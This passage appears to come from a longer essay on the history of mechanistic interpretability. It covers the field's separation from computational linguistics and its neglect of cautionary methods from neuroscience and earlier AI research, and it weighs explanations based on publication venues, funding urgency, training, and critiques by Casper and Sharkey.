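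Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah's group at OpenAI published its work on circuits in Distill, an online journal known for interactive graphics. Some of the group then moved to Anthropic, turned to language models and published on the company's website. Others joined through the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, chat groups on Discord and Slack, and invitation-only workshops. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic research appeared in such places until mid-2023 and rarely reached academic venues. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing, because a better understanding of models might help others build dangerous ones.

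Many computational linguists didn't know that the new mechanistic community existed, and mechanistic researchers may have taken the linguists' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. The two groups also came from parts of AI that had little contact. In 2020, papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, were more than three times as likely to cite the main computer-vision conference as to cite any computational-linguistics conference.

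Newcomers learned a shortened history, as popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. In an influential 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to Kevin Meng's work on editing facts, although Jesse Vig's and Atticus Geiger's groups had applied the technique to neural networks two years earlier. Nanda described the new field as distinct partly in its culture and "research taste". In 2024 Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, wondered whether work called "mechanistic" differed from other work mainly in its "authors' social network".

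Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from language research, so this is one side's history. They also sort papers into communities by the lead author's background, which makes the social explanation partly true by definition. But they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and the dates and venues are easy to check.

The separation has since narrowed. Mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to general machine-learning conferences, and the organizers of BlackboxNLP invited several of them to a panel in 2023. Nanda conceded there that this effort had not extended to specialist natural-language-processing venues. One obstacle was an ACL preprint policy, which the association dropped in 2024.

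### Whose work did they reinvent?

The documented complaints began when the mechanistic community started to publish more formally. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* as important work but said that it "fails to engage" with about five years of research on the same topics. Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others said that particular findings were already known or published. Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch mechanistic researchers rediscover manifolds with unusual shapes.

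None of the complaints, as Saphra and Wiegreffe quote them, mentions neuroscience. Belinkov's complaint is about a paper that opened with a debate from cognitive neuroscience but, in his view, missed much of the nearest AI research. Neglect of neuroscience and neglect of earlier AI research can therefore occur separately. The evidence for the second is better because named researchers pointed to specific papers on the same kind of model, often with the same method.

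Several of neuroscience's warnings had also already reached AI before mechanistic researchers needed them:

| Warning | Neuroscience | Earlier AI research | Methods popular in mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful decoder can do the work itself | 2005 | 2019 | 2025 |
| A random or lifeless system can give impressive results | 2009 | 2018 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Classifier weights don't show where a signal is | 2013 | 2017 | 2023 |

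The top row of the last column refers to Sutter's proof about flexible mappings. The middle row refers to the random baselines that Anthropic used for a one-layer model in 2023 and Heap's group used for larger models in 2025. The bottom row refers to Marks and Tegmark's explanation of why probes find poor steering directions. A version of each warning had already been available within AI for five to seven years. Language researchers had found probing methods that seemed to get more information from random word vectors than from trained ones.

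Mechanistic researchers could therefore have found these warnings in the proceedings of a neighbouring AI conference, in familiar notation and about familiar systems, without reading a neuroimaging journal. This weakens the explanation that they missed the warnings because AI was too distant from neuroscience.

Publication venues probably account for much of mechanistic researchers' neglect of earlier language research, but not for much of the neglect of neuroscience, which language researchers shared. Reviewers at ACL could have told mechanistic researchers about older work on probes, but would have been less likely to mention fMRI. Hewitt and Liang's paper on control tasks went through review at a leading language conference and cites no neuroscience, while Olah's unreviewed 2021 note is almost entirely about neuroscience.

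### Counting citations

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to study the exchange between neuroscience and AI as a whole. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports his conclusion that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Most of what neuroscience borrows from AI is tools, while much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte adds that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience.

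The Transmitter published two commentaries on his analysis. According to the summaries on its *NeuroAI* page, one argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence and suggests following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other stresses that the absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience is substantial and rising, and notes that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain.

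The number of AI papers that cite neuroscience can grow while their share of all AI papers shrinks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI papers cite neuroscience in one year, and 500 of 20,000 do so some years later. The number has risen fivefold, but the share has dropped from 10% to 2.5%. The number is the better measure of how much work a neuroscientist could contribute to, while the share is a better indication of what a typical AI researcher reads.

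The history of interpretability supports the first commentary, but it also contains citations that would exaggerate neuroscience's influence. Wandell's advice on tuning curves appears in an acknowledgement, which a citation graph leaves out. The Montréal report on activation maximization cites Olshausen and Field only for their image patches, but a graph would still record a link to neuroscience. The DeepMind team cited Barrett's theory of compensation in 2018, four years before other researchers discovered backup heads by accident. A citation shows that someone knew a paper existed, but finding out whether the paper's warning had any effect requires looking at the experiments.

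Duarte's results cover all of AI, most of which has nothing to do with explaining networks. Interpretability could easily have closer ties to neuroscience than AI in general does, since someone mapping a language model's neurons can use Hubel and Wiesel's work even if the model's designers have no use for it. Still, Duarte's description of which ideas cross over from neuroscience fits interpretability fairly well. Receptive fields, concept cells and sparse coding all date from before 2006, while the statistical safeguards that neuroimaging researchers introduced from 2009 onwards took longer to arrive or came from elsewhere.

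### Urgency, money and training

Many mechanistic researchers entered the field because they feared advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and hoped understanding models would help prevent it. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years has a reason to start experiments now and read the background later. The same concern attracted money. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gave millions in grants for mechanistic research.

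Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been a main entry point into interpretability research for people from outside machine learning. Student societies at elite universities also discuss AI risk and mechanistic interpretability over free meals. Doctoral students in neuroscience or linguistics spend years reading their field's literature, including its old disputes, whereas newcomers on a short research programme need a result within months and will naturally rely on the guide a mentor recommends. If that guide covers only work since 2021, newcomers are unlikely to learn about earlier research.

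Company laboratories had more mixed effects. DeepMind hired Barrett and Morcos, and Anthropic hired Bricken and Lindsey, all of whom knew the older work. But a large laboratory's choices also influence other researchers. Anthropic's first big sparse-autoencoder paper prompted many follow-up studies, few of which repeated its check on whether features recur. The researchers knew about the check from reading the paper, but a better autoencoder probably made a better paper than carefully repeating the old checks did.

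The funding also led language researchers to increasingly describe themselves, and work they were already doing, as "mechanistic." Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to students looking for advisers and funders looking for people to fund. When a label brings grants and an audience, researchers benefit from presenting an old method as part of a new movement and have little reason to point out how old it is.

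Urgency also had benefits, because researchers who post first drafts let others correct their mistakes. Lee Sharkey and his co-authors posted incomplete results on sparse autoencoders in 2022, and other researchers fixed shrinkage within about 16 months. Corrections came more slowly in neuroimaging. Researchers began scanning people with fMRI in the early 1990s, and many were still publishing circular analyses in 2008. The well-known papers on circular analysis and the dead fish came out in 2009, and researchers did not report the problem with cluster tests until 2016.

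Many of those neuroscientists missed their own field's warnings, even though they had trained in it and published in its leading journals. The essay *Trading places*, in The Transmitter, describes neuroscientists making a similar mistake when borrowing from machine learning, adopting its prediction contests and leaderboards but few of its warnings. Researchers in any field can quickly adopt a tool that produces results and put off considering the reasons to doubt it, because those create extra work.

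### Casper's critique

The best-known criticism from inside AI safety is *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of forum posts by Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT. He argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety were a small, close-knit group that had cut itself off from related work and so kept reinventing or renaming it. For example, he connected superposition and polysemantic neurons with older research on disentanglement, which tries to give each factor in the data its own place in a network. He also compared reverse-engineering a network with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification.

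Casper also complained that the research had produced few tools that engineers would choose to use. He wanted researchers to compare their methods with alternatives and test them on practical problems, such as finding faults deliberately planted in a network. DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position two years later, after its sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods.

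His charge of renaming is stronger against the community than against its leading papers. Elhage and colleagues discussed disentanglement in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and their theory concerns the specific case of a network with more features than dimensions, which the older name doesn't distinguish. A distinction like that can justify a new word, but a newcomer who searches for "superposition" won't find the older papers.

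Casper drew his examples mostly from computer science, so they are stronger evidence that interpretability researchers neglected other work within AI than that they neglected neuroscience. But if he was right that isolation caused this neglect, it would have kept out neuroscience too.

### An inherited paradigm?

Sharkey has argued that mechanistic interpretability owes more to neuroscience than its researchers realize. *Mech Interp Is Not Pre-paradigmatic* (2025) argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited largely from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks. Sharkey was responding to people who often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it still lacks the shared concepts and standards that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought a mature science needs.

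According to Sharkey, researchers adopted the idea that a network represents features in the activity of its neurons, and the habit of looking for those features one by one. Polysemantic neurons caused problems for the first version of this programme. The second version, built on superposition and sparse dictionaries, had reached a crisis of its own by 2025. He hoped a third version would break networks down by their weights instead of their activations.

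If he is right, interpretability researchers began with neuroscience's picture of what there is to find, and some inherited it from textbooks on neural networks without reading any neuroscience. This would explain why they adopted neuroscience's classical concepts so easily but not its warnings. The concepts were part of neural network research by the 1980s, when Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues were writing about distributed representations. Warnings such as the salmon scan and the papers on circular analysis came more than twenty years later, so nobody could have inherited them in the same way.

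A weakness of this argument is that nearly any study of a network will examine what its units respond to, so this resemblance is weak evidence that interpretability borrowed from neuroscience. Stronger evidence would be an assumption that researchers kept despite having no reason to apply it to artificial networks. The focus on single neurons might be an example, since neuroscientists recorded one neuron at a time because their electrodes could do no more, while interpretability researchers could have started with whole layers.

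A critic commenting on Sharkey's essay accepted the comparison to neuroscience but objected that his history left out explainable AI, the larger field that also tries to explain models' decisions. The critic pointed out that Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from methods with known weaknesses, and that mechanistic methods then repeatedly failed in the same ways. The critic thought reading more widely in machine learning and causal discovery would be easier than turning to neuroscience.

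The random-weights test supports this objection. Some saliency maps failed it in 2018, and description scores for sparse autoencoders did badly on it in 2025. The 2018 result had helped to discredit saliency maps, so anyone who knew why Olah wanted a new name had a reason to try the test early, as Bricken's group did.

### Was it reasonable to start afresh?

The best defence of the mechanistic researchers is that they had full access to their networks, while neuroscientists have only limited access to brains. Barrett and colleagues list this difference first among the obstacles to sharing methods. A researcher who can read every weight might sensibly try the obvious new experiments before studying neuroscientists' workarounds for limited access.

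The defence is convincing in computer vision. When Olah's group began, most interpretability research on images consisted of saliency maps, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the study of circuits was "crucial and novel" there. The group also drew on vision science, consulting its researchers and borrowing their stimuli.

Full access to a model may be a reason not to read neuroscience journals, but it can't be a reason to ignore the computational linguists who studied language models. They had the same access and had already spent five years removing neurons, training probes and arguing about what the results meant. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the new community's methods for language models as a direct continuation of that existing field.

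Full access to a model is also a better reason for ignoring neuroscience's methods than for ignoring its warnings. Knowing all the weights makes spike-triggered averages unnecessary, but it doesn't prevent a researcher from testing 1,024 attention heads and reporting the one that scored best by chance. Checking was often easy, too, since retraining a dictionary with a second seed or running a probe on a model with random weights takes far less effort than mastering another discipline.

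### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and they overlap. For example, a researcher with a neuroscience doctorate is also more likely to work at a large company and to publish in a journal. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and most of the evidence needed to test them is public.

If training matters most, papers with at least one neuroscientist author should include more of the relevant controls than other papers on the same method from the same year. To test this, readers who don't know the authors' backgrounds could check a sample of papers for those controls. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other included a control such as a random baseline, about 42 papers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group, made up of papers that acknowledge a neuroscientist's advice,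 would show whether advice can substitute for training.

Comparing the forum version of a study with its later conference version could show which controls and citations appeared in between. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, including those of Cunningham's paper on sparse autoencoders. If reviewers regularly asked for older language research and almost never for neuroscience, that would confirm that peer review corrects neglect of the first but not the second.

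Incentives to work quickly should lead researchers to skip inconvenient checks whether those come from brain imaging, statistics or nearby colleagues. Shrinkage fits this, since any textbook on the lasso described the effect and the first large autoencoders had it anyway. So does the fact that few of Anthropic's followers repeated its checks. A stronger test would be whether researchers start including a random baseline within a year of a conference requiring one, without reading any more neuroscience than before. If they do, ignorance of neuroscience was not the main obstacle.

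The case for starting afresh depends on how much harm missing the warnings did. The case would look good if most of the warnings concerned problems that full access removes, or if researchers corrected the rest soon after a method became popular. Corrections did come soon for shrinkage, after 16 months, and for powerful probes, after three years. Random baselines for sparse autoencoders in large models took longer, and no one has yet compared a transformer's circuits with rewired copies. On present evidence, isolation from other AI researchers and weak rewards for checking explain more of the missed warnings than unfamiliarity with the brain. The work of Morcos, Dähne and Olshausen is the main evidence that familiarity helps.
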